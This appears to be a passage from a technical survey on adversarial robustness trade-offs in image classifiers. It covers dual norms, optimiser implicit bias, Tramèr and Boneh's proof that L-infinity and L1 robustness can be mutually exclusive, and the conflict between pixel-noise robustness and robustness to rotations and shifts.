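Demontis and colleagues tested SVMs with different penalties on spam filtering and malicious PDF detection. In both tasks, the SVM with a penalty on its largest weight was the most robust as the attacker changed more words or keywords. On MNIST digits, SVMs with this kind of penalty were more secure against L1 attacks, and those with an L2 penalty were more secure against L2 attacks. They ran no L-infinity attacks, so their evidence for the L-infinity side of the tradeoff is theoretical.

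A NeurIPS 2019 review of Tramèr and Boneh's paper names both works as precedents and asks for a discussion of dual norms. The reviewer says the earlier result shows that an optimal classifier against one norm will be vulnerable to attacks in the dual norm. That is too strong as a general statement, since equal weights are optimal against both norms when all features are equally informative. Tramèr and Boneh cite the earlier work as showing a trade-off for linear classifiers, and their own proof covers every classifier on one particular distribution.

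### How the optimiser selects a norm

A linear model can favour one norm even without a penalty or adversarial training. When there are more features than training examples, many sets of weights usually classify every example correctly, and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) determines which set the weights approach during training. Researchers call this effect implicit bias.

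In the 401-feature example, a linear classifier is trained on the two class means alone, with all weights starting at zero, so the gradient stays proportional to μ throughout training.

- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, so it uses the strong feature alone.
- Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so each weak feature gets a tenth of the strong feature's weight.
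- Sign gradient descent moves every weight by the same amount, so all the weights end up equal.

These solutions have the largest possible L-infinity, L2 and L1 margins respectively. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues showed in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) that the same correspondence holds for any linearly separable data, under conditions on the loss and step size. In their experiments on synthetic data, the differences in robustness grew with the number of features per training example.

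Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its steps resemble those of sign gradient descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam with decreasing step sizes approaches the linear classifier with the largest "L-infinity margin". They named this margin after the norm of the weights. It is the score divided by the largest absolute weight, which equals the L1 distance to the decision boundary. In this setting, Adam is therefore biased towards L1 robustness.

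Their proof leaves out the small constant (10⁻⁸ by default) that Adam adds to the divisor for stability. With the constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and approaches the largest L2 margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) showed in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that both results describe the same training run at different times. When the constant is small, Adam first nearly maximises the L1 margin, and its L2 margin approaches the maximum only much later. Their analysis assumes that Adam uses the full training set at every step. With small batches, Adam can lose its bias towards L1 robustness and approach a solution that depends on the data, according to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025).

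The choice of optimiser still matters under adversarial training. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) showed that adversarially training a linear model on separable data amounts to minimising a weighted sum of two norms of w, the norm the optimiser favours and the dual of the attacker's norm. The weight on the dual norm grows with the attack budget, and at the largest budget that still allows perfect robust training accuracy, all the optimisers reach the same solution. At smaller budgets the choice of optimiser can matter a great deal. In one simulation with few training examples and L-infinity attacks, gradient descent and coordinate descent differed by more than 20 percentage points in the gap between robust training and test accuracy.

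These theorems are about margins on the training examples, and the weights with the largest training margin are not always the most robust on new inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues found that an L2 penalty can generalise better than an L1 penalty, even against L-infinity attacks, when most input values are zero but the true rule uses many features.

### Limits beyond linear models

In a neural network, the gradient of the score with respect to the input takes the place of w, and it changes from one picture to the next. The distance formula holds only within the region around the picture where the network is linear. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear, but a norm ball can extend across many pieces. Croce and Hein show that a linear classifier robust within two norm balls is also robust within their convex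 hull, but for this reason they treat the result as only a rule of thumb for ReLU networks.

The equivalence with regularisation also weakens for kernel SVMs, which apply a linear classifier to a transformed version of the input. Xu and colleagues extended the equivalence to these models, but their attacker perturbs the transformed features. The norm on those features is its own dual, so the theorem no longer distinguishes L1 from L-infinity changes to pixels.

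The same optimiser can favour different norms, even for some networks whose output is linear in the input. Tsilivis and colleagues write each weight as a difference of two squares and train the numbers being squared. Gradient descent then favours a small L1 norm of w instead of a small L2 norm, and so favours L-infinity robustness. For linear networks with more than two layers, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved in *Watch Your Step* that Adam with a constant learning rate does not maximise any fixed margin, and that the solution can depend on the starting weights.

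The linear rule can mislead when applied to neural networks. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.2. Sign gradient descent achieved higher robust test accuracy than gradient descent, by 4.11 percentage points on average, even though it favours L1 robustness in a linear model and so might be expected to do worse here.

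The CIFAR-10 results nevertheless follow the order the linear example predicts. In Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 experiment, the L2 specialist came between the L-infinity and L1 specialists under both L-infinity and L1 attacks, just as the L2-optimal weights do in the table above. This agreement is suggestive, but a non-linear classifier might still avoid the trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh describe settings in which only a non-linear classifier can be robust to both L-infinity and L1 changes. A trade-off among linear classifiers can therefore reflect the limits of linear models as well as a conflict in the data.

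## The proof that L-infinity and L1 robustness can exclude each other

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that the conflict between L-infinity and L1 robustness can come entirely from the data. For some artificial data, each type of change is easy to resist on its own, but no classifier, linear or non-linear, does better than random guessing on average over the two.

### The distribution

The data come from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, who used them to study a different conflict, between L-infinity robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature x₀ and d weak features:

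$$x_0=\begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The strong feature equals the label with probability p₀, which Tsipras and colleagues suggest thinking of as 0.95. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the label. The constant α sets how informative the weak features are as a group.

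When η is 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the sum of all d weak features has a mean of yα√d and a standard deviation of √d, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(α), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For α = 2 this is 97.7% whatever the value of d, even though each feature gets weaker as d grows.

These data closely resemble the 401-feature example above for linear classifiers, except that the strong feature takes only the values +1 and −1.

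An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη. The weak features then look exactly as if they came from the other class, while x₀ barely needs to change. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with at least 1 − δ accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most δp₀/(1 − p₀) accuracy against this attacker. If p₀ is 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

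The bound follows from the 5% of unaltered inputs whose strong feature, x₀, has the wrong sign. On these mixed inputs, x₀ points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. The L-infinity attack turns most ordinary inputs into mixed inputs that look the same but for which x₀ is right. A classifier that errs on at most 1% of all unaltered inputs can misclassify at most a fifth of the naturally mixed ones, so it can correctly classify at most a fifth of the attacker's mixed inputs.

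A classifier can then withstand the L-infinity attack only by relying on x₀, which gives it an accuracy of 95%. Tramèr and Boneh added an L1 attacker who defeats this strategy by reversing x₀.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Let R(f; S) be the adversarial error of a classifier f against a perturbation set S, which is 1 minus its robust accuracy. With two classes, the perturbation sets S₁ and S₂ are mutually exclusive if

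$$\frac{R(f;S_1)+R(f;S_2)}{2}\;\ge\;\frac12\qquad\text{for every classifier } f$$

Tramèr and Boneh write the threshold for |C| classes as 1/|C|. This equals the error rate of random guessing only when there are two classes. With ten classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the matching threshold would be 1 − 1/|C|. All their theorems concern two classes, where the formulas agree.

Whether two perturbation sets are mutually exclusive depends on the data and the budgets as well as the norms. Any two sets satisfy the definition if both are so large that no classifier can withstand either. Mutual exclusivity therefore implies a trade-off only when some classifier resists S₁ well and another resists S₂ well.

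Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 concerns the distribution above, an L-infinity budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2. For every classifier f,

$$\frac{R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)}{2}\;\ge\;\frac12$$

The result holds for every p₀, α and d. A classifier that always outputs +1 attains the bound, since it is right on half of all inputs under any attack. Union error is never smaller than average error, so no classifier can exceed 50% union accuracy either.

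### A worked example

With d = 400 and α = 2, η is 0.1 and the budgets are 0.2 for L-infinity and 2 for L1. Both budgets are small compared with the inputs, since the noise in each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a typical input has an L1 norm of about 320. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers in per cent, with p₀ set to 0.95.

| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | L-infinity, budget 0.2 | L1, budget 2 | Average under attack |
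|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.1 | 49.7 |
| Most accurate classifier on unaltered inputs | 99.2 | 7.5 | 87.3 | 47.4 |
| Always +1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A change of 0.2 cannot flip the sign of x₀, so a classifier that predicts from that sign is as accurate under the L-infinity attack as without it. An L1 attacker can use its whole budget of 2 to change x₀ from +1 to −1 or the reverse, which makes this classifier wrong every time.

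For inputs labelled +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. An L1 change of 2 lowers the mean to 38, which hardly affects accuracy. The L-infinity attacker lowers each of the 400 features by 0.2, which lowers the mean by 80, to −40. The classifier is then correct only when the noise raises the sum by more than two standard deviations.

The classifier in the third row uses the sign of 2.94x₀ + 0.2(x₁ + … + x₄₀₀), which weighs the features optimally for unaltered data. It has the highest accuracy without an attack, but combining x₀ with the weak features does not raise its average accuracy under attack. The L-infinity attacker still overwhelms the score by changing the weak features, and the L1 attacker lowers accuracy by changing x₀.

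The first two classifiers are specialists with robust accuracies of 95.0% and 97.1%, so the benchmark for a single model with no trade-off is their average, 96.1%. The theorem limits every model's average to 50%, which is 46 points lower. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's best jointly trained model fell 4.5 points short of the corresponding benchmark.

### The proof

The proof uses one fixed attack for each norm. The pair (+, −) denotes inputs whose strong feature follows the distribution for label +1 and whose weak features follow the distribution for label −1. The other sign pairs are defined the same way. Unaltered inputs are (+, +) or (−, −).

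1. The L-infinity attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature and leaves x₀ alone. The largest single change is 2η, which is within the budget. The mean of each weak feature moves from yη to −yη and the noise stays the same, so (+, +) inputs become (+, −) and (−, −) inputs become (−, +).

2. The L1 attacker subtracts 2x₀ from the strong feature, which reverses its sign, and leaves the weak features alone. Since x₀ is +1 or −1, the total change is exactly 2. Now (+, +) inputs become (−, +) and (−, −) inputs become (+, −).

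3. Both attacks therefore produce the same two kinds of mixed input, but with opposite true labels:

| Mixed input | True label after the L-infinity attack | True label after the L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| (+, −) | +1 | −1 |
| (−, +) | −1 | +1 |

4. Let u be the probability that f outputs +1 on a (+, −) input, and v the probability that it outputs +1 on a (−, +) input. Half of all inputs have each label, so the accuracies under the two attacks are

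$$A_\infty=\tfrac12\,u+\tfrac12\,(1-v),\qquad A_1=\tfrac12\,v+\tfrac12\,(1-u)$$

5. Adding them cancels u and v:

$$A_\infty+A_1=1$$

6. An attacker who can choose any change within the budget does at least as much damage as these fixed attacks. The two robust accuracies therefore sum to at most 1, and the average adversarial error is at least ½.

Suppose a classifier outputs +1 on 80% of (+, −) inputs and on 10% of (−, +) inputs. Its accuracy is 85% under the L-infinity attack and 15% under the L1 attack. Changing its answer on any mixed input raises its accuracy under one attack and lowers it by the same amount under the other.

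The last step applies a more general rule. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) has a lemma for two normally distributed classes whose means an attacker can shift. If the shift stays within the attacker's budget, any classifier's robust error on the original classes is at least its ordinary error on the shifted ones. One permitted shift that makes the classes hard to tell apart is therefore enough to prove that no classifier can be robust. Tramèr and Boneh's proof uses two shifts, and although some classifier can withstand each one alone, no classifier can withstand both.

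### Model size, training and data

The proof holds for any classifier f, including a linear rule, a network of any size or a lookup table. The classifier can have been trained on any amount of data or written by someone who knows the distribution exactly. The proof also covers classifiers with random outputs, because u and v can be probabilities that come from the classifier's own randomness. Tsipras and colleagues say that their own trade-off likewise persists with unlimited data.

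Neither attack uses the classifier or its gradients, so the result can't come from a peculiarity of the attacks on a particular network either. The L-infinity attacker needs the true label and the value of η, while the L1 attacker needs only the value of x₀.

Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks can succeed on this distribution and still leave a model vulnerable to L1 attacks. Tsipras and colleagues studied a linear SVM on this distribution, with η at least 4/√d and p₀ at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives an accuracy above 99% on unaltered inputs and below 1% under the L-infinity attack. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p₀ both on unaltered inputs and against every L-infinity budget below 1. If 2η is less than 1, Theorem 1 then limits the same model's L1 accuracy to 1 − p₀, which falls as L-infinity accuracy rises and is 5% when p₀ is 0.95.

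The theorem assumes that neither attack changes the correct label, which is less obvious for these data than for a photograph with faint noise. After the L-infinity attack, an input labelled +1 can have x₀ = +1 and every weak feature at its new mean of −0.1. In unaltered data with p₀ = 0.95, the odds that such an input belongs to class −1 are about 157 to 1. A classifier that resists the attack must still assign the input to class +1, despite evidence for class −1 that would be nearly conclusive without an attacker.

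The result also depends on the budgets. With an L-infinity budget of 1.5η, for example, some non-linear classifiers beat guessing against both norms, even if the L1 budget is 3. Tramèr and Boneh describe their distribution as much simpler than real images. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper doubted that this kind of model was enough to explain adversarial examples, pointing to the milder trade-off on CIFAR-10.

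### Detecting the type of attack

A detector that sends each input to the right specialist might seem to get around the theorem. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved for a toy task that different perturbation types produce different distributions of adversarial examples, so a detector can tell them apart. They also argue that an attacker on their detector-based system, PROTECTOR, faces a trade-off, because a change that fools the detector tends to work less well against the specialist. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than 5% against the union of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

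This approach cannot work against the two attacks in Tramèr and Boneh's proof. Both turn the data into the same half-and-half mixture of (+, −) and (−, +) inputs, so a detector cannot tell them apart. A detector combined with two specialists is also a classifier, so Theorem 1 applies to it. Detection can help only where the attacks change the inputs in distinguishable ways, as on the 2022 toy task.

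### Other pairs of norms

L1 and L-infinity are the extreme case of a wider conflict. Reversing x₀ costs 2 in every norm, because only one feature changes. Reversing the weak features means changing d features by 2η each, and the Lp cost of that is

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}(2\eta)^p\Big)^{1/p}=2\eta\,d^{1/p}=2\alpha\,d^{\,1/p-1/2}$$

As d grows, the weak features become harder to reverse for p below 2, because the exponent is positive, and easier to reverse for p above 2, because it is negative. The perturbation sizes needed to reverse them when α = 2 are as follows.

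| Norm | Reversing x₀ | Reversing 400 weak features | Reversing 10,000 weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 80 | 400 |
| L1.5 | 2 | 10.9 | 18.6 |
| L2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| L3 | 2 | 1.47 | 0.86 |
| L-infinity | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

If Lp and Lq are dual norms, such as L1 and L-infinity or L1.5 and L3, then 1/q − 1/2 equals 1/2 − 1/p. The size of the perturbation needed to reverse the weak features therefore grows with d in one norm exactly as fast as it shrinks in the other. Tramèr and Boneh use this to extend their theorem to every dual pair with p < 2. x₀ is more robust than the weak features under the Lq attack but less robust under the Lp attack. The same proof works with an Lp budget of 2, enough to reverse x₀, and an Lq budget of 2αd^(1/q − 1/2), enough to reverse the weak features.

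The two rates are symmetric because L1 and L-infinity are dual norms, but the proof doesn't depend on duality. The same argument works for any Lp norm with p below 2 paired with any with p above 2, such as L1 with L3. When d is large enough, a classifier that uses only x₀ is robust to one attack, and a classifier that uses the sum of the weak features is robust to the other.

L2 is the borderline because the exponent is zero there, so reversing the weak features takes an L2 change of 2α however large the input is. The proof still applies to an L2 budget of 2 and an L-infinity budget of 2η, so no classifier averages better than 50% against the two. But whether L2 robustness conflicts with L-infinity robustness depends on α. When α is 2, an L2 change of 2 spread over all the weak features brings the mean of their sum to zero, and the classifier that uses this sum drops to 50%. When α is 4,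 the same change leaves it 97.7% accurate, so the weak features give strong L2 robustness that a classifier has to give up to resist L-infinity perturbations.

### Concentric spheres

An earlier paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), deals with L2 and L-infinity directly. It places the two classes on concentric spheres and compares the boundaries that suit each norm best, called decision axes. A point is on a norm's decision axis if its nearest points in the two classes are equally far away in that norm.

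For L2, the decision axis is simply the sphere halfway between the two. For L-infinity it has a different shape, because an L-infinity ball is a cube and its corners reach much further than its faces in high dimensions. Let the spheres have radii r₁ < r₂ in n dimensions. Put a cube with sides of length 2Δ on top of the inner sphere, so that the centre of its bottom face touches the sphere's highest point, and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then at L-infinity distance Δ from both classes, so it lies on the decision axis. An upper corner has n − 1 coordinates of size Δ and a height of r₁ + 2Δ, which gives

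$$(n-1)\Delta^2+(r_1+2\Delta)^2=r_2^2$$

$$\Delta=\frac{-2r_1+\sqrt{r_1^2+3r_2^2+n\,(r_2^2-r_1^2)}}{n+3}$$

For fixed radii, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The centre of the cube is directly above the point where it touches the inner sphere, so Δ is also the L2 distance between those two points. With radii of 1 and 2, the L2 decision axis stays 0.5 away from both spheres, whatever the dimension. The L-infinity decision axis comes within 0.15 of the inner sphere when n is 100, and within 0.017 when n is 10,000, so an L2 attacker can cross it with a tiny change. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on such spheres with a loss designed for L-infinity robustness, the networks became less robust to L2 attacks as the dimension grew.

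Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to dispute a diagnosis by Schott and colleagues, who had found that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept only 35% accuracy under L2 attacks and described it as overfitting to L-infinity. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the network did exactly what it was trained to do, since the best boundary for one norm differs from the best for another. They add that Schott and colleagues' own models show the same pattern. One had 80% accuracy under L2 attacks and 8% under L-infinity attacks, while a variant had 39% under L2 and 77% under L-infinity. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect the decision axes to differ whenever the classes are noticeably curved, which they think is the usual case.

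Their conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms is stronger than the spheres example supports. They measure a boundary's robustness by its shortest distance to the data, and by this measure the halfway sphere is optimal for both L-infinity and L2. In the direction where all coordinates are equal, the two spheres are only (r₂ − r₁)/√n apart in the L-infinity norm, so no boundary can stay more than half that distance from both, and the halfway sphere reaches this limit. With radii of 1 and 2 and n = 100, both boundaries are 0.05 from the data in L-infinity, but the halfway sphere is also 0.5 from the data in L2.

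On the spheres, therefore, the loss affects a network that learns the L-infinity decision axis, and it falls mainly on the inner class. A network that learns the halfway sphere instead avoids the loss. On Tramèr and Boneh's distribution, the limit applies equally to both classes, and no alternative boundary avoids it.

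## Pixel noise against rotations and translations

None of the norm balls discussed so far describes rotations and translations, so comparing perturbation sizes in two norms can't show whether robustness to pixel noise conflicts with robustness to rotation. Answering that question requires separate measurements and a separate proof.

### Spatial robustness after L-infinity training

Engstrom and colleagues used their grid search over rotations and shifts to attack ordinary and L-infinity-trained networks. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

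| Data and training | Unaltered pictures | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.7 | 34.1 | 72.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.2 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

On MNIST, the ordinary network had little robustness to the combined attack, and L-infinity training removed almost all of it. The loss came from shifts, since accuracy under rotations alone rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the combined attack rose. It fell under shifts alone and under rotations alone, but accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, by 12 points. Of the unaltered pictures the L-infinity network classified correctly, 74% were still classified correctly under every shift and 26% under every rotation, compared with 71% and 27% for the ordinary network.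 Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness largely orthogonal, which fits their CIFAR-10 results better than their MNIST results.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) found the opposite pattern in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network kept 25.9% accuracy under rotations and shifts, while an L-infinity-trained network kept 18.5%. On MNIST, both kinds of network scored below 1%. L-infinity training can therefore reduce spatial robustness, depending on the dataset and the training recipe.

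Losses in the other direction are harder to detect. In experiments by Tramèr and Boneh and by Rowe and colleagues, networks trained only against rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks also had 0%, so training against rotations and shifts could not have lowered accuracy further at these budgets.

### A rotation as a moved feature

Tramèr and Boneh prove that a conflict can come from the data by reusing the distribution from their L1 proof, which has one strong feature x₀ and d weak ones, and arranging the features on a grid like pixels. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing that a classifier could use, and a rotation or shift matters only if it moves x₀. They therefore model a small rotation or shift as a rearrangement that sends x₀ to one of N fixed positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in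 each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

The strong feature x₀ also now follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, instead of being exactly +1 or −1. Otherwise a classifier could find x₀ wherever it moved by looking for one of those two exact values.

A classifier can withstand the moves by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but an L-infinity attacker can reverse those. A classifier that relies on x₀ withstands the L-infinity attack but fails when x₀ moves. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 shows that no other classifier escapes the problem either. For an L-infinity budget of 2η and N positions, every classifier f satisfies

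$$\frac{R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_{\text{RT}})}{2}\;\ge\;\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

where S_RT is the set of rotations and translations, and the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows. Tramèr and Boneh call the two perturbation types "nearly" mutually exclusive because of this term.

### Hiding the strong feature

In the L1 proof, the attacker reverses x₀ directly. A rotation cannot change any value, so the spatial attacker has to make x₀ appear reversed by putting another feature in its place.

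For an input labelled +1 with d = 400, α = 2 and N = 49, the strong feature x₀ is typically near +1, and its 48 neighbours have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 10 of these neighbours lie between −1.5 and −0.5, where the strong feature of a −1 input would usually lie. The attacker moves one of them to the position of x₀ and puts x₀ among the other neighbours, where it doesn't stand out because about 13 of them already lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

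The formal proof has five steps. As before, (+, −) denotes inputs whose strong feature follows label +1 and whose weak features follow label −1.

1. The L-infinity attacker reverses the weak features, so (−, −) inputs become (−, +) inputs with the true label −1.
2. The spatial attacker starts from a (+, +) input and swaps x₀ with the feature at a randomly chosen one of the N positions. The result is almost indistinguishable from an input made up only of weak features.
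3. Shuffling a (−, +) input in the same way also gives something almost indistinguishable from an input of only weak features. The attacker can therefore undo the shuffle as if the input had started as (−, +), which means choosing a plausible "strong" feature for label −1 and moving it into place.
4. After both moves, x₀ is still in one of the N positions, so the attack is within budget. The input now looks almost exactly like a (−, +) input, but its true label is +1.
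5. Both attackers thus produce nearly the same inputs with opposite labels. The algebra of the L1 proof then gives a sum of the two robust accuracies of at most 1 + O(1/√N).

The remaining term reflects a faint trace of the attack, which leaves one extra value near +1 among the N positions. This is weak evidence of an attack because the number of such values already varies by about three from input to input when N is 49. That variation grows with √N, so the trace gets fainter as the attacker gets more positions to choose from.

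### The case of 49 positions

The theorem doesn't give the size of the term for a given N, so Tramèr and Boneh estimated it by simulation with 100,000 samples, setting α to 2, N to 49 and d to at least 200. The classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ has an error of at most 8% under the L-infinity attack. The classifier that ignores the 49 positions and sums the other features has an error of at most 5% under the spatial attack. Any single classifier has an average error of about 42.5% or more.

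A single model can therefore reach at most about 57.5% average robust accuracy, while the two specialists reach at least 93.5% on their own attacks. This 36-point loss is smaller than the 46 points in the worked L1 example, but far larger than any measured on real images with joint training.

In Tramèr and Boneh's data model, only position distinguishes a strong feature from a weak one with a similar value. In a photograph, however, a truck's wheel has a recognisable shape, and its pixels move together when the picture rotates, so a classifier can recognise it in a new place. The theorem applies to real images only to the extent that networks depend on features they can't recognise in a new position.

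### Losses under joint training

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against both L-infinity noise and the range of rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues had used. Rowe and colleagues later repeated the comparison with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the unaltered and altered pictures. Both groups used the max strategy, and the benchmark is again a single model that matches both specialists.

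| Experiment | Union accuracy (%) | Union benchmark (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Average benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | 83.8 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 93.0 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Rowe and colleagues, MNIST | 91.3 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Rowe and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 49.9 | 53.0 | 64.0 | 67.7 |

Every joint model falls short on both measures. Joint training still recovers most of the accuracy that specialists lose when they must resist both perturbation types. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the L-infinity specialists had union accuracies of only 0.2% on MNIST and 8.7% on CIFAR-10, and the spatial specialists had 0.0% on both. On MNIST, the joint model was 9.0 points less accurate than the spatial specialist under rotations and shifts, but only 1.8 points less accurate than the L-infinity specialist under L-infinity noise.

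The union shortfall is smaller in the later experiments, at 2.6 points instead of 7.6 on MNIST and 3.2 instead of 5.3 on CIFAR-10. The networks, training losses and attacks differ, so the whole improvement cannot be credited to TRADES. But a conflict determined entirely by the data would not depend on the training method, and the size of the drop on MNIST suggests that part of the 2019 shortfall was avoidable.

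### Training for larger rotations or stronger noise

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Can we have it all?*, varied the strength of training for each type of robustness, whereas comparing one specialist with one joint model shows a loss at a single pair of budgets. They trained equivariant networks, whose architecture builds in a response to shifts or rotations, on progressively larger transformations. Spatial robustness improved, but robustness to pixel noise worsened. As the noise budget in adversarial training grew, networks also became less robust to spatial transformations.

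If accuracy under rotation keeps falling as models are trained against larger pixel noise, that is better evidence of a trade-off than a difference between two models, which might come from a quirk of one training run. It still doesn't show that the data cause the trade-off, because training against larger noise usually also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, which by itself lowers accuracy under rotation.

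*Can we have it all?* also proves a quantitative trade-off for simple artificial data. One step of the proof uses a cyclic code, a set of strings in which circularly shifting any string gives a string that is also in the set. Any two different strings in this code differ in at least 3/8 of their positions, so a shift either leaves a string unchanged or changes at least 3/8 of it. The pixel noise, by contrast, changes each value by at most 4/√d, where d is the number of features. For 400 features, this limit is 0.2. Tramèr and Boneh use the same L-infinity budget of 4/√d in their numerical case.

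Kamath and colleagues try to improve the trade-off with a curriculum that starts with mild perturbations of both kinds and gradually makes them harder. They report that it improves spatial and pixel robustness at the same time. An improvement in both means that the usual training had not reached the best available compromise.

### Sparse and dense features

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, offer a reason why real networks lose one kind of robustness when they gain the other. They distinguish global transformations, such as rotating or shifting the whole picture, from local distortions, in which a "flow" attack moves each pixel separately. Using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 (photographs of objects), they trained networks against L-infinity noise with different numbers of attack steps, then tested them under both kinds of spatial attack. They counted only pictures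 that a network classified correctly without an attack, which removes most of the effect of lower ordinary accuracy.

As robustness to pixel noise increased, robustness to global transformations tended to fall, though it fluctuated, while robustness to local distortions rose steadily on all three datasets. "Spatial robustness" therefore covers different properties, which don't all conflict with pixel robustness. The flow attacks that produce local distortions mostly rearrange pixels in small regions where colours change sharply, so they resemble pixel noise more than rotations do.

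To explain the difference, Sun and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's score for the correct class. They averaged the gradients over 100 noisy copies of each picture to make the maps less erratic. Networks trained against pixel noise had sparse maps concentrated on the outlines of objects, as did networks trained against flow attacks, though less cleanly. Networks trained against rotations and shifts had dense maps spread over many pixels. Sun and colleagues suggest that these networks have to use more pixel locations because an object may appear in any of them. They think a network cannot easily have both a sparse and a dense representation, and they call the trade-off fundamental.

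Their own scores cast doubt on that word. The table shows the CIFAR-10 scores, each of which is the average accuracy in per cent over several attack strengths.

| Training | Pixel noise | Local distortions | Global transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| Pixel noise only | 70.2 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| Both spatial types | 12.1 | 83.6 | 41.0 |
| All types, equal weights | 49.7 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
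| All types, adjusted weights | 51.7 | 80.4 | 66.4 |

Training against pixel noise alone cut the score for global transformations by 38 points. Yet the networks trained against all the perturbation types scored higher under global transformations than both the ordinary network and the network trained only on spatial attacks. The spatial-only network is therefore a poor benchmark, since its score was evidently far below the best achievable. The jointly trained networks did lose about 20 points under pixel noise, which is a substantial loss.

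The last row of the table comes from Pareto training, which recalculates the loss weights at every training step. A model is Pareto-optimal if no measure can improve without another getting worse. Pareto training improved slightly on equal weights at this noise budget, and somewhat more when Sun and colleagues trained with stronger noise.

The saliency maps show what different kinds of training produce. They don't rule out a network that recognises an outline wherever it appears. Such a network would need sparse features that move with the object.

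### Equivariant networks

Equivariant networks aim to provide such features. A layer is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. Ordinary convolutions are equivariant to shifts because they apply the same weights at every position, and group-equivariant networks extend this to other transformations, often 90-degree rotations. If the final layers discard position and orientation, the output is invariant, meaning that the label stays the same when the image is shifted or rotated.

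A perfectly invariant classifier would lose no accuracy to rotations and shifts, so its union accuracy would equal its L-infinity accuracy. Any trade-off would then depend on whether invariance itself makes pixel robustness harder. It does on Tramèr and Boneh's distribution, because a classifier that ignores which of the N positions a value came from can't tell x₀ from its neighbours, and x₀ is the only feature it could rely on under L-infinity noise.

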